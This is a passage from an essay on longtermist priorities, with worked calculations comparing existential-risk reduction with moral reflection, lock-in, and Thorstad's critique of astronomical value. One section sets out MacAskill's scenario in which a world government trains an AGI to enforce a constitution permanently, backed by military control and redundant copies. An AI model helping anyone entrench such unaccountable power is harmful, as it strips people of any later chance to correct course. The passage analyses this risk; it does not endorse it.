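MacAskill and Assadi divide the value of any action into a part that comes from P and a part that comes from K. They compare the action, x, with a baseline, b, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. The gain in expected value is then

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

They call the first term existential impact and the second trajectory impact.

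Suppose a programme of philosophical work helps people recognise a danger, raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 81%, and also makes a surviving future 5% better. If the surviving future was worth 1 before, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 and the trajectory impact is 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.0405. Someone who looked only at existential impact would miss about four-fifths of the benefit.

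In that example both terms are positive. In a case that MacAskill and Assadi call Strong World Government, they have opposite signs. Small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, so that civilisation would be worth 5% less at all later times. If a surviving future without the government is worth 1, then

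existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

overall impact = −0.04.

Maxipok recommends the government all the same, because a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

The result depends on the danger ending with the century. If the same 1% risk came back every century without the government, the chance of survival would fall below 95% after six centuries (0.99^6 is about 94%), and the government would be the better choice even with its 5% loss. The example still shows that maxipok can give the wrong answer.

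MacAskill thinks a wide range of cultures would help humanity reflect well, and the world government in this case reduces that range to make people safe. If people accept many such trades before they start reflecting, they may be safer but worse at reflecting. Counting only the years lost to delay would miss this harm.

MacAskill and Assadi would replace maxipok's single aim with work on "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. If the probability of survival is 80%, a decision meets that standard by raising it to 80.08% or by making a surviving future 0.1% better.

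### How much better the future could be

Reflection can add a lot to K only if a surviving future would otherwise fall well short of the best one. In *Better Futures*, his 2025 essay series for Forethought, MacAskill argues that it would. He multiplies two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. The series sets "best feasible" at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

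For illustration he puts Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, and says that his own views are close to these numbers. The future is then worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Perfecting the futures in which humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. In general, the ratio of the two gains is

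S × (1 − F) / (F × (1 − S)),

where S is Surviving and F is Flourishing. At 95% and 5% it is 361, and at 99% and 1% it is 9,801. With the first set of numbers, raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing the risk entirely.

MacAskill, crediting the economist Philip Trammell, adds that a world that needs saving from extinction is more likely than others to be uncoordinated and badly run, so it will probably achieve less if saved. If such worlds were worth 5% of the best feasible future instead of 10%, removing all the risk would gain only 1 point, and the ratio would rise from 36 to 72.

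These ratios overstate what reflection can do. Since Surviving covers only this century, a catastrophe in a later century lowers Flourishing. Part of the gap between 10% and 100% may therefore come from risk that later safety work could remove. MacAskill's proposals for closing the gap include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values and making fair rules for settling space. Reflection might help with all of these, but he doesn't estimate how much it would contribute.

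The low figure for Flourishing also depends on one's moral theory. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, a happy society that stays in one solar system achieves almost none of the possible value, since humanity could reach about 10^22 stars. But anyone who maximises total welfare should also prefer a 10% chance of a wonderful society 20 times as large, with a 90% chance of extinction, to the certainty of the smaller one, because the gamble has twice the expected value. In the symposium, MacAskill himself found this preference problematic. If size adds less and less value, a society of happy people around one star may be close to the best possible, and reflection has less to add once humanity gets there. MacAskill thinks that views with diminishing value have serious problems too.

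Reflection can raise K without persuading everyone. Suppose different groups settle different parts of space, and 30% of the resources go to people who have worked out the best use for them, while the other 70% achieve 10% of what they could. The future is then worth 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 10% = 37% of the best feasible one, nearly four times the original 10%.

On MacAskill's numbers, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight of Surviving. But if Flourishing is only 10%, gaining one point means raising it by a tenth, which may be much harder than gaining one point of Surviving. MacAskill calls this tractability problem the strongest argument against his view, and he concludes only that work on Flourishing and work on Surviving have roughly similar priority.

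MacAskill hopes that the neglect of this work makes up for some of its difficulty. In the symposium he said that the US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. By that measure, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed all of them, whereas hardly anyone would pay to see distant resources put to their best use. Toby Tremlett, who organised the discussion, replied that government departments use the $10 million figure for far smaller trade-offs, and doubted that it is useful for thinking about extinction. MacAskill's better evidence is that about a decade earlier he had been very sceptical that anyone could do useful work on the risk of AI taking over, and dozens of organisations now do it.

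### Arel's comparison

Jordan Arel tried to compare reflection with safety work numerically in *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?*, a draft he posted for review in 2025. He endorses none of its conclusions. He uses AI safety as a stand-in for all work against extinction, and "optimal reflection" for whichever process of thinking about humanity's future has the highest expected value. The Long Reflection is one candidate. He suggests that extra work on reflection is plausibly as valuable as extra work on extinction if:

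- reflection is at most 33% likely to succeed at present, and security from extinction at least 44% likely;
- successful reflection would make the future at least ten times as valuable;
- extra work on reflection is at least as tractable as extra work on extinction;
- reflection doesn't significantly increase extinction risk.

A short formula reproduces these numbers. Let q be the chance that a surviving humanity reflects successfully, and suppose that this makes the future m times as valuable. Counting a surviving future without reflection as 1,

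expected value = P × (1 + (m − 1) × q).

Raising q by one percentage point is worth

P × (m − 1) / (1 + (m − 1) × q)

times as much as raising P by one point. With P at 4/9 (about 44%), q at 1/3 and m at 10, this is (4/9 × 9) / (1 + 3) = 1, so the two are exactly equal.

Arel found it surprising that reflection would be only 4/3 as valuable as safety work even if its gains were infinite. As m grows without limit, the ratio in the formula approaches P / q, which is 4/9 divided by 1/3, or 4/3. Arel's explanation is that humanity has to survive in order to reflect, so anything that makes reflection more valuable also makes survival more valuable.

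The small difference comes from assuming that reflection already has a one-in-three chance of success. If its chance were only 1%, surviving would rarely lead to reflection, and larger gains would favour reflection much more strongly:

| How good successful reflection makes the future | One point on reflection, relative to one on safety, if q is 1/3 | The same, if q is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as good | 0.04 | 0.04 |
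| Twice as good | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 10 times as good | 1 | 3.7 |
| 100 times as good | 1.3 | 22 |
| Infinitely good | 1.3 | 44 |

The formula can also be used to judge whether to postpone reflection. On Arel's figures, a year of safety work that cuts the risk by one in a million isn't worth doing if the delay lowers the chance of successful reflection by more than one in a million. If reflection would only double the value of the future, that chance could fall by up to three in a million before the delay did net harm. "Whether reflection can wait without loss" considers how much the chance might fall each year.

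Arel thinks tractability decides which work is more valuable for people to do today. He very roughly estimates that 1,200 people work on AI safety and 100 or fewer on reflection, so easy opportunities probably remain in reflection. In his preliminary model, extra work on reflection is plausibly five times as valuable as extra work on AI safety. He thinks the biggest obstacle may be persuading decision-makers, since reflection, unlike AI safety, doesn't yet have concrete proposals to show them. His fivefold estimate leaves out how reflection might help avoid later dangers, which he thinks could be its main benefit.

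### Dividing the effort

Expected value is P times K, so effort is best divided when moving a person from either kind of work to the other gains nothing. At that point, one more person would raise P and K by the same proportion. If both kinds of work have diminishing returns, this usually means doing some of each.

Suppose 100 people can work on either safety or moral reflection, and existential risk starts at 20%. Every 20 people who work on safety halve the remaining risk, and every 20 who work on reflection achieve half of the improvement it could still bring. The best split then depends on the total improvement that reflection could make to the future. These rates are invented, and different ones would change the results.

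| Most that reflection could add to a surviving future | People on safety | People on reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% or less | 100 | 0 |
| 1% | 93 | 7 |
| 10% | 61 | 39 |
| 50% | 43 | 57 |
| 100% | 37 | 63 |
| 900% (ten times as good) | 28 | 72 |
| No limit | 27 | 73 |

Putting everyone on safety work is best only if reflection could make a surviving future less than about 0.6% better. A hundred people on safety bring the risk down to about 0.6%, and in that case even the last of them does more good than the first person to reflect would. However valuable reflection is, at least 27 people should stay on safety, for the reason Arel gives. His estimate of 1,200 people on safety and 100 on reflection is close to the split in the table's row for a 1% improvement. If reflection could make the future even 10% better, that would be much too few people reflecting.

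Without diminishing returns, putting everyone on one task can be best. Suppose that neither safety work nor reflection achieves anything unless all 100 people do it, so splitting them would waste everyone's effort. Safety work would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 100%, a proportional increase of 25%. All 100 should therefore reflect if reflection would improve the future by more than 25%, and otherwise work on safety.

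One more person or small donor doesn't need to copy the best overall split. If the best split of effort is 43% on reducing existential risk and 57% on reflection, but the actual split is 90% and 10%, all new effort should go to reflection until the actual split is much closer to the best one.

The table assumes that nobody else will ever do the reflecting. If others are sure to do it next year, reflecting now gains at most about one part in a billion, far below the 0.6% threshold, so all 100 people should do safety work. Next year's 100 people can also count on others to reflect later.

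### The 2025 vote

From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, debated the claim that work on "reducing the chance of our extinction" does more good than work to improve the futures in which we survive. The question was where the next talented person or funder would do the most good. In *Announcing*, Tremlett (2025) explained that users would mark their position on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement. According to Arel, the mean and median positions were about the same and barely favoured improving the futures in which we survive.

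That is weak evidence, because the voters chose to take part and understood the question differently. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, defined "our" as all intelligent life that began on Earth. Under that definition, it might not count as extinction if AI systems killed all humans and survived. Cotton-Barratt therefore treated most work on existential risk from AI as improving the futures in which "we" survive. Another voter, William Kiely, ignored the definition because it changed the ordinary meaning of the question. So some people who agreed about what work to do may have voted on opposite sides.

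The comments suggest that many voters cared most about tractability. One thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable, and others doubted that anyone could do it. Tremlett was uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists, since he would now probably reject a vision of the future that seemed fine a century ago. Maxime Riché asked him about giving advanced AI the goal of working out which goals to pursue, as in a long reflection. That would commit nobody to today's values, though Tremlett still doubted that people could reliably give an AI any particular values. A reader of MacAskill and Assadi's summary similarly objected that rival governments could more easily agree to avoid ending the world than agree on what to lock in. Reflection avoids part of that problem, because governments can agree to postpone permanent choices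 without agreeing on what to choose.

Some voters weren't convinced that the future would be good on balance, and one said the most honest answer was to admit ignorance. If K is below zero, raising P makes things worse, while raising K still helps. Doubt about whether survival is good is therefore a reason to reflect on that question before assigning everyone available to safety work.

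## Whether reflection can wait without loss

The third premise of the postponement argument assumes that people can reflect just as well a year later and can still act on what they conclude. If a civilisation can survive and still lose the chance to reflect, even a tiny yearly probability of that happening could outweigh the one part in a billion otherwise lost by delaying a year.

### The case for leaving it to later people

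Later people will probably know more than we do, so they may be better judges of what makes a future good. Bostrom went further in his reply to Beckstead, suggesting that decent civilisations drift towards the best track. He also said that a promising aim for action now is to create a civilisation that people could trust "to resolve normative uncertainty well". Such a civilisation would find the answers to moral questions that thought can settle, and for the rest it would look for compromises that benefit everyone. If survivors are likely to build a civilisation like that anyway, moral philosophy done now adds little, because they will redo it with better tools.

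Bostrom's case for keeping options open while people are unsure about ethics supports the same conclusion, since a civilisation that survives with poor values may be able to improve them later.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe and dispute a similar argument about AI. On this argument, if superintelligence is badly misaligned, pursuing aims its makers never intended, it will take over and nothing else will matter. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems, so either way they need to work only on alignment now. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that some work should wait, such as searching by hand for new medicines, which achieves little if AI will soon do it far faster.

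But an option has value only if people can use it. The subjects of a permanent tyranny couldn't start a long reflection, and their rulers might not want one. In most of the worst futures where humanity survives, nobody is free to choose again, so the case for keeping options open is weakest for those futures.

### Dichotomy and the reasons for it

Waiting would be much safer if nearly every civilisation that avoided catastrophe ended up close to the best possible one. This is half of a claim called Dichotomy, which holds that likely futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, with little in between. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy so that nothing people do can move a future into the middle. To get from Dichotomy to maxipok, they also assume, for the sake of argument, that people can change the probability of a near-worthless future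 and that differences among the good futures are small.

Bostrom's idea that civilisations converge would support Dichotomy. MacAskill and Assadi compare it to the pull of a planet, which captures any object that comes close enough, while others escape. On this view, a civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach perhaps 90%.

They doubt that survivors would all converge, and give the counterexample of an immortal dictator who doesn't care about morality. They also consider an economic argument for convergence. People benefit less from each extra unit they spend on themselves, but may value each extra unit spent on doing good equally. Suppose someone wants nothing more for herself after spending 100 units. With 1,000 units she gives 90% to moral causes, and with a million she gives 99.99%. In a very rich future, even people with only a weak wish to do good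 could give nearly everything to moral causes.

That argument fails if some selfish wants have no limit. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies. If many people each want to be the richest, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. And people who do spend on moral causes may choose the wrong ones, such as filling galaxies with temples to their god.

In 2026, a commenter on the forum summary of the paper argued in partial reply that people who want to do whatever is right, rather than some particular thing they already think right, should agree more as they share information. This is plausible, but it shows only that their futures would be similar, since they could agree and still be wrong.

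Dichotomy would also follow if value had a low ceiling. On one such view, the value of a future is

V = f(total wellbeing),

where f always rises as wellbeing grows but never passes some limit. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy, free people at any one time, with little suffering even among animals. Few of us would give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction, however good the better future was. If that world is already near the ceiling, survivors could reach it without much moral philosophy, and waiting would be safe.

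The view that value has a ceiling has odd consequences. How much good an action does now would depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens fared, since their wellbeing counts towards the same ceiling. If the universe already contains a great deal of wellbeing elsewhere, any change we make is small by comparison, and value changes almost in proportion to the wellbeing we add or remove. Someone who believes in the ceiling would then act much like someone who thinks value has no limit.

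The ceiling is also much more plausible for good futures than for bad ones. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If only good futures have a ceiling, the worst future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as a utopia around one star is good, because humanity could reach about that many star systems. A one in 10^22 chance of such a future would then make survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi point out that someone who believed this might favour extinction, contrary to maxipok. The same commenter thought such hells very unlikely as long as people can end their own lives, except for suffering created as a threat.

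The last argument for Dichotomy is that the best uses of resources may be vastly better than almost all other likely uses. In MacAskill and Assadi's precise version, the other good uses are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as the best ones. A civilisation would then either find the best use or achieve almost nothing by comparison.

There is little evidence on whether the best possible experiences are vastly better than the best people have had. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical signal, and the same may be true of pleasure. A thought experiment also counts against vast differences. Most people would probably choose a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives over a 0.1% chance of ten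 years of the best experience possible, with neutral years otherwise. Yet the gamble would have the higher expected value if the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better. MacAskill and Assadi concede that we may lack the imagination to judge, and remain agnostic.

This last claim would not support the postponement argument even if it were true. A civilisation that never worked out the best use of its resources would lose more than 99.9% of what it could have had. It would therefore matter enormously that somebody reflected, and it is in doubt whether anyone would.

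### Divided resources and uncertainty

One of MacAskill and Assadi's objections to Dichotomy applies whichever argument for it someone prefers. Different groups may control different parts of space, and some may use their share well while others waste it. The future's value could then fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum, depending on how the shares are divided.

The commenter replied that dividing space among very many groups could have the opposite effect. If each of ten groups had an even chance of using its share well, the proportion used well would typically be within about 16 percentage points of a half. With 10,000 groups, it would typically be within half a point, so nearly all futures that reached that stage would be about equally good, and the main task would be to reach it. However, this assumes that each group's chance is fixed. If better debate before settlement raised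 each group's chance from 50% to 51%, the future would gain 1% of its greatest possible value, however many groups there were.

The other objection concerns uncertainty about Dichotomy. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of possible futures will give substantial probability to futures in the middle. Dichotomy could still dominate their overall forecast if the best futures would be far better under it than under the smooth view. But by the same reasoning, more extreme theories would dominate Dichotomy. Suppose the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than ordinary ones on one theory, and a hundred thousand times better on another. Unless the second theory is at least a hundred times less likely, it contributes more to the expected value, and a still more extreme theory may contribute more again. The total could grow without limit, which MacAskill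 and Assadi take as a sign that this way of comparing theories gives extreme ones too much weight.

### Weaker versions

These objections do not rule out Cotton-Barratt's weaker version of Dichotomy, on which most lock-ins that make things worse would destroy at least 90% of the value. This version allows for exceptions such as an even division of space. In 2024 he had already sketched a rough distribution with many near-worthless futures, many great ones and a few hellish ones. He also expected a good number of merely fine or bad futures, whose value would be small compared with that of the great ones.

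He explains the gap by saying that a great future needs many decisions to go right. That would almost never happen by luck, so in nearly all the great futures a decision-making process gets them right systematically. Another commenter on MacAskill and Assadi's summary similarly thought that the value of a surviving future depends mostly on whether a thorough process of reflection happens at all, and on what share of resources people then use in line with its conclusions.

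Anyone who accepts a weaker version of this kind has less reason to think reflection can wait. Survival gives humanity a chance at a great future, but without a good way of making decisions, humanity ends up with a fine or bad one instead. On the strict version, delay is harmless only if the process that leads to the best outcome will start by itself.

### How the chance to reflect could close

Lock-in doesn't have to stop a society from changing. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) uses a broader definition by the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They consider a feature of the future locked in when there was real uncertainty about how it would turn out, and an event has since ruled out most of the possibilities. By this definition, a dictator who could change course but never will has locked in his values.

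Until now, rulers have died, their successors have disagreed with them, and rivals have conquered their countries. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove these brakes. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, in the hands of a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. The government would:

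1. train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal;
2. give it control of the police and the army, or build their machines to obey the constitution;
3. keep copies of the system in many places, so that no accident could destroy it;
4. bring back the original copy from time to time, to check that later versions hadn't drifted.

He compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty permanent, if each could verify how the other's machines would behave.

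Such rulers might not need to suppress anyone. If people can choose the preferences of the AI systems that make up most of a future population, and perhaps those of their own children, rulers could fill the world with citizens who sincerely approve of the regime. Even without such rulers, parents who passed on their moral views perfectly would stop new generations from questioning old views, which has often improved them.

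Space settlement could also make the division of resources permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives out in a minute. If a group can defend a star system against much stronger attackers, which the distances between stars suggest is possible, whoever arrives first may keep it for good. A "finders keepers" rule would then divide nearly all resources according to who was powerful when settlement began.

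Lock-in can also begin with temporary power. MacAskill imagines leaders who can hold on to power for only ten years but use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The chance to reflect could therefore be lost well before anyone has the technology to make a regime permanent.

Any estimate of how likely this is will be a matter of judgement. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. In the 2025 essay, MacAskill estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives reasons for this figure but no calculation, and it depends heavily on his view that AGI will probably come soon and speed up technology enormously.

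The commenter who raised the point about many groups also doubted that AI could keep values fixed. An AI that enforces a constitution will keep learning about the world, and new evidence might change what its concepts mean. It might also sometimes act at random, which would leave a small chance of escape. Reloading the original copy is meant to catch such changes, but it might miss some. Even a one-in-a-million chance of escape each year would make a difference, because a bad regime would then last a million years on average, which is a thousandth of a billion-year future.

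### What can't be left until later

Most moral questions don't have to be answered before AGI arrives, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons why some preparations must start earlier. For example, AI might be able to help people seize a country before it can solve the country's political problems. A superintelligence that those people later controlled would not help anyone restore the balance of power.

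Early rules also tend to last. In 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027 and noted that the previous significant one had lasted nearly 60 years. New treaties can take years to negotiate. Officials and company heads often serve for years, so whoever holds power when AGI arrives may still hold it when the important choices come up.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. If the United States and China each have some chance of dominating the other through superintelligence, both might now agree to share its benefits. A certain 20% of all power and resources is worth more to most governments than a 20% chance of having everything. After the race, the winner has no reason to sign. (A government that valued each extra unit of power equally would see no difference between the two offers, so the bargain depends on its caring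 less about the later units.)

By contrast, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences will probably come late enough that most preparation for them can wait. Some moral reflection could wait too, and people could leave the theory of value to their descendants. But if decisions about the rights of digital minds, the values trained into AI systems or the rules for claiming space are about to become permanent, those questions can't wait.

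### The model with lock-in

The earlier model counted only lost time as the cost of delay, at one part in a billion a year. Suppose that each year of waiting also carries a 1% chance that something gets settled badly for ever, costing a tenth of whatever the future would otherwise be worth. The added cost is

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001 per year,

or one part in a thousand, a million times the old cost. In the first case, where existential risk starts at 10% and falls by 1% of itself each year, the first year of safety work cuts the risk by exactly 0.001. That doesn't exceed the new cost, so the wait falls from about 1,400 years to none. A smaller yearly chance still shortens it a great deal.

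| Yearly chance of losing 10% of the future's value | Added cost of one year's delay | Wait if risk falls 1% of itself each year | Wait if R(t) = 10% / (1 + 0.01t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | none | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 230 years | 220 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 460 years | 900 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 690 years | 3,100 years |

The top row is pessimistic, since a 1% yearly chance means a 63% chance of at least one such loss in a century. The second row implies about 10% per century, which is closer to treating lock-in as roughly as likely as extinction. Even in the last row, where such a loss would happen after 100,000 years on average, the 100,000-year wait on the slower curve shrinks to about 3,100 years. If a bad regime lasted only a million years of a billion-year future, as in the escape example, the expected losses in the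 top row would fall a thousandfold and its waits would match those in the last row.

Lock-in also creates a best date to start reflecting for people who follow maxipok and count never reflecting as a catastrophe. They have no such date if waiting never makes reflection less likely. But if each year of waiting removes one thousandth of the remaining chance that humanity will reflect, the best date on the first risk curve is about ten years away.

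All this assumes that reflecting would end the danger. If a dictator could seize power just as easily after the reflection as before it, starting early wouldn't remove the danger.

### When safety work also prevents lock-in

Some work reduces both kinds of danger. Rules that prevent AI-assisted coups protect people from tyranny and may also keep dangerous weapons away from reckless people. Whether such work should come before reflection depends largely on how long the reflection will take, because lock-in could also happen in the meantime.

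Suppose that a year of safety work permanently cuts the yearly chance of lock-in by 1% of itself, and that reflection takes N years. A year's delay exposes humanity to one more year at the present chance, but makes each of the N years of reflection 1% safer. The two effects cancel when

N × 1% = 1,

that is, when reflection takes 100 years. In that case lock-in makes no difference to the starting date, and the wait is about 1,400 years again. If reflection takes 50 years, half of the added cost remains, but it shrinks each year at the same rate as the existential risk, so waiting still pays for about 1,300 years. If the danger would end as soon as reflection began, the cost is the full one in a thousand in the first year and the wait is none, as before.

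If the debate is to last MacAskill's 10,000 years, the case for doing some of this work first is overwhelming. At a 1% yearly chance of lock-in, humanity would have practically no hope of finishing the debate with every option still open. Anyone who wants a very long reflection has to make the world safe from lock-in, and critics of the postponement argument should accept this as a reason for delay.

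Other safety work makes lock-in more likely. Mass surveillance could catch a terrorist building a bioweapon, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it would also help an authoritarian government find dissenters. The strong world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example would prevent extinction by bioterrorism but lock in more authoritarian control. Since safety work can either help or hinder later reflection, people would have to judge each task separately.

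### Good reflective governance

In 2024, Cotton-Barratt took a position between starting moral reflection now and leaving all of it to later generations. He suggested that people can usually make specific plans for less than about 20 years ahead, and can rarely predict the effects of their actions beyond perhaps a thousand years. To affect the very long run, they therefore have to push the world into a self-sustaining state. Extinction is one such state. Another, he argued, is good reflective governance, in which a civilisation makes decisions well enough to pass on an equally good or better way of making them.

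Unlike a long reflection, pursuing Cotton-Barratt's aim needn't be a separate phase. People might go on reflecting forever, dealing with new questions as they come up. In the postponement argument, they must choose between a year of safety and a year of reflection, but someone who accepts Cotton-Barratt's aim can improve how decisions are made while dealing with the dangers.

He thinks it is too early to commit to a particular form of reflective governance, because nobody yet knows what it needs and several bad forms would keep themselves going. A thoughtful dictatorship might reflect forever and still miss what matters. He worries more about leaving out an essential ingredient than about including too many, since a good process could discard what it didn't need. Some ingredients might corrupt the process, though. For now, he favours encouraging truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, building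 tools that help with them, and studying what good reflective governance would look like.

Cotton-Barratt's advice to aim beyond the planning horizon could become another way of postponing. If people can plan only 20 years ahead, the horizon moves forward every year, and a target kept beyond it never gets closer. But his reason for caution is ignorance, which research can reduce. The advice works if people do that research instead of repeating in each generation that it is too early.

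### Holding choices open

If people aren't ready to make permanent choices, they can try to stop anyone from making them yet. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should carry reauthorisation clauses, so that they lapse after a fixed period unless people approve them again. The period might be 20 years, or it might end after computers had done a certain amount of work, in case AI greatly sped up events. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

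Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect four years after that. MacAskill says that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project.

He suggests temporarily limiting claims to resources in space, perhaps starting only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also require international consent for travel beyond the solar system. On Ord's figures for receding galaxies, a 20-year ban on settlement would lose about four parts in a billion of what humanity could reach. The ban would be worthwhile if it reduced by more than one in 25 million the chance of a mistake that lost 10% of the future.

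Countries might not keep to such a ban, and the US government is currently permissive about private companies extracting resources in space. MacAskill warns that he hasn't examined his proposals deeply and expects many to turn out misguided or even harmful. If they did work, they would also reduce the loss from postponement. With every permanent choice safely on hold, the yearly loss from lock-in would fall towards zero, and the wait in the first case would grow back towards 1,400 years.

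A sunset clause could counter this by ending the delay automatically unless people voted to extend it. For example, humanity might agree to put safety first for 20 years and then begin a large public programme of moral reflection. Those who wanted more time would have to show what another 20 years of safety work would achieve, and win a vote. They might win every time, since each generation of voters could find the argument for delay as persuasive as the last did, but they could no longer postpone reflection by doing nothing.

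The same default would be dangerous for a ban on claiming space. If the ban lapsed because governments couldn't agree on a replacement, countries would race to claim space before anyone had decided how to share it. A ban that continued until governments agreed on something better would avoid that race, but a government that liked the ban could keep it forever by refusing to agree.

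## Whether a tiny cut in risk really has astronomical value

In the earlier models, people stop putting safety first once a year's work cuts existential risk by less than about one part in a billion. In daily life, hardly anyone would give up a year of something valuable for odds like that. Under the postponement argument, the sacrifice is worth making because the future may be so large that even a tiny chance of saving it has a high expected value. But a small cut in risk may not save much of the future, and expected value may be a bad guide when probabilities are very small.

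### Bostrom's smallest cut

In 2013 Bostrom went far below one in a billion. He took his estimate that the future could hold 10^52 lives, gave it only a 1% chance of being right, and asked what it would be worth to cut existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. His answer was a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10^20 lives. But his inputs give

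10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives,

ten billion times more than he states. Correcting the slip helps his case, though his conclusion is the same with either number. One might argue, he writes, that even the tiniest cut in risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain.

This calculation multiplies the cut by the whole future, so it assumes that people who escape one danger will go on to have that future. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that they will face other dangers in later centuries. On Bostrom's lower figure of 10^16 lives, humanity stays on Earth for a billion years, or ten million centuries. To have even a 10^-8 chance of lasting that long, it would need a risk below about two in a million in every century. Ord's estimate for this century is about 90,000 times higher. A cut of 10^-8 in the total risk may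 therefore require an enormous drop in the risk per century, and people today have little control over the risk in most of those centuries.

### What one safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out the value of safety with what he calls the Simple Model, which he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, v. Each century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

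v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r) / r,

or about v/r when r is small. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f of itself and leave later centuries as they were. Their chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. If they survive, they get this century's value plus the future after it, which together come to v/r. The gain is

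f × r × v/r = f × v.

The value of cutting risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because people who survive the higher risk have a shorter expected future. Removing all of this century's risk gains only one century of value. Cutting it by a trillionth of itself gains a trillionth of that value, or about a hundredth of one life if ten billion people live in a century. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more.

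He then changes the model to try to preserve the high value of safety. If people cut the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the gain is that cut times v/r. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is then worth 0.005 centuries when the risk is 20% and half a century when it is 0.2%. So safety work is worth less the more dangerous the world is, while most people who worry about existential risk assume the opposite.

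Later centuries might also be better than this one, for example because more people live in them. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, measured in centuries like the present one.

| How good the Nth century from now is | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as this one | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| N times as good | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
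| N² times as good | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| N³ times as good | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

The last row could describe settlers who spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad is wary of assuming such an expansion, because it would have to start soon and continue for many centuries, while demographers expect the human population to shrink. Even with that growth, a 20% risk per century limits the value of the cut to about 60 centuries.

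People might instead lower the risk in every century. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth five ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths, to 2%, is worth 45 centuries. A lasting cut becomes astronomically valuable only when it leaves almost no risk.

Thorstad shows how much a high background risk can raise a published cost estimate. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that cuts the risk from biological disasters by 1% of its current level. With one of their three methods for estimating that risk, the programme costs $18 to $50 for each year of life it saves. They leave out every other danger. If the total risk is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, and if the programme also protects only this century, to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health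 charities save a year of life for about $100. However, if the total risk is 1% and the protection lasts, the original figures hardly change.

### A short dangerous period

Many people who think the risk is high now expect it to fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought a civilisation might invent weapons that could destroy it and then learn to control them. In Thorstad's version, the risk stays at r for N centuries and then drops for ever to a lower level. If a future at that lower level is worth S, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

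f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

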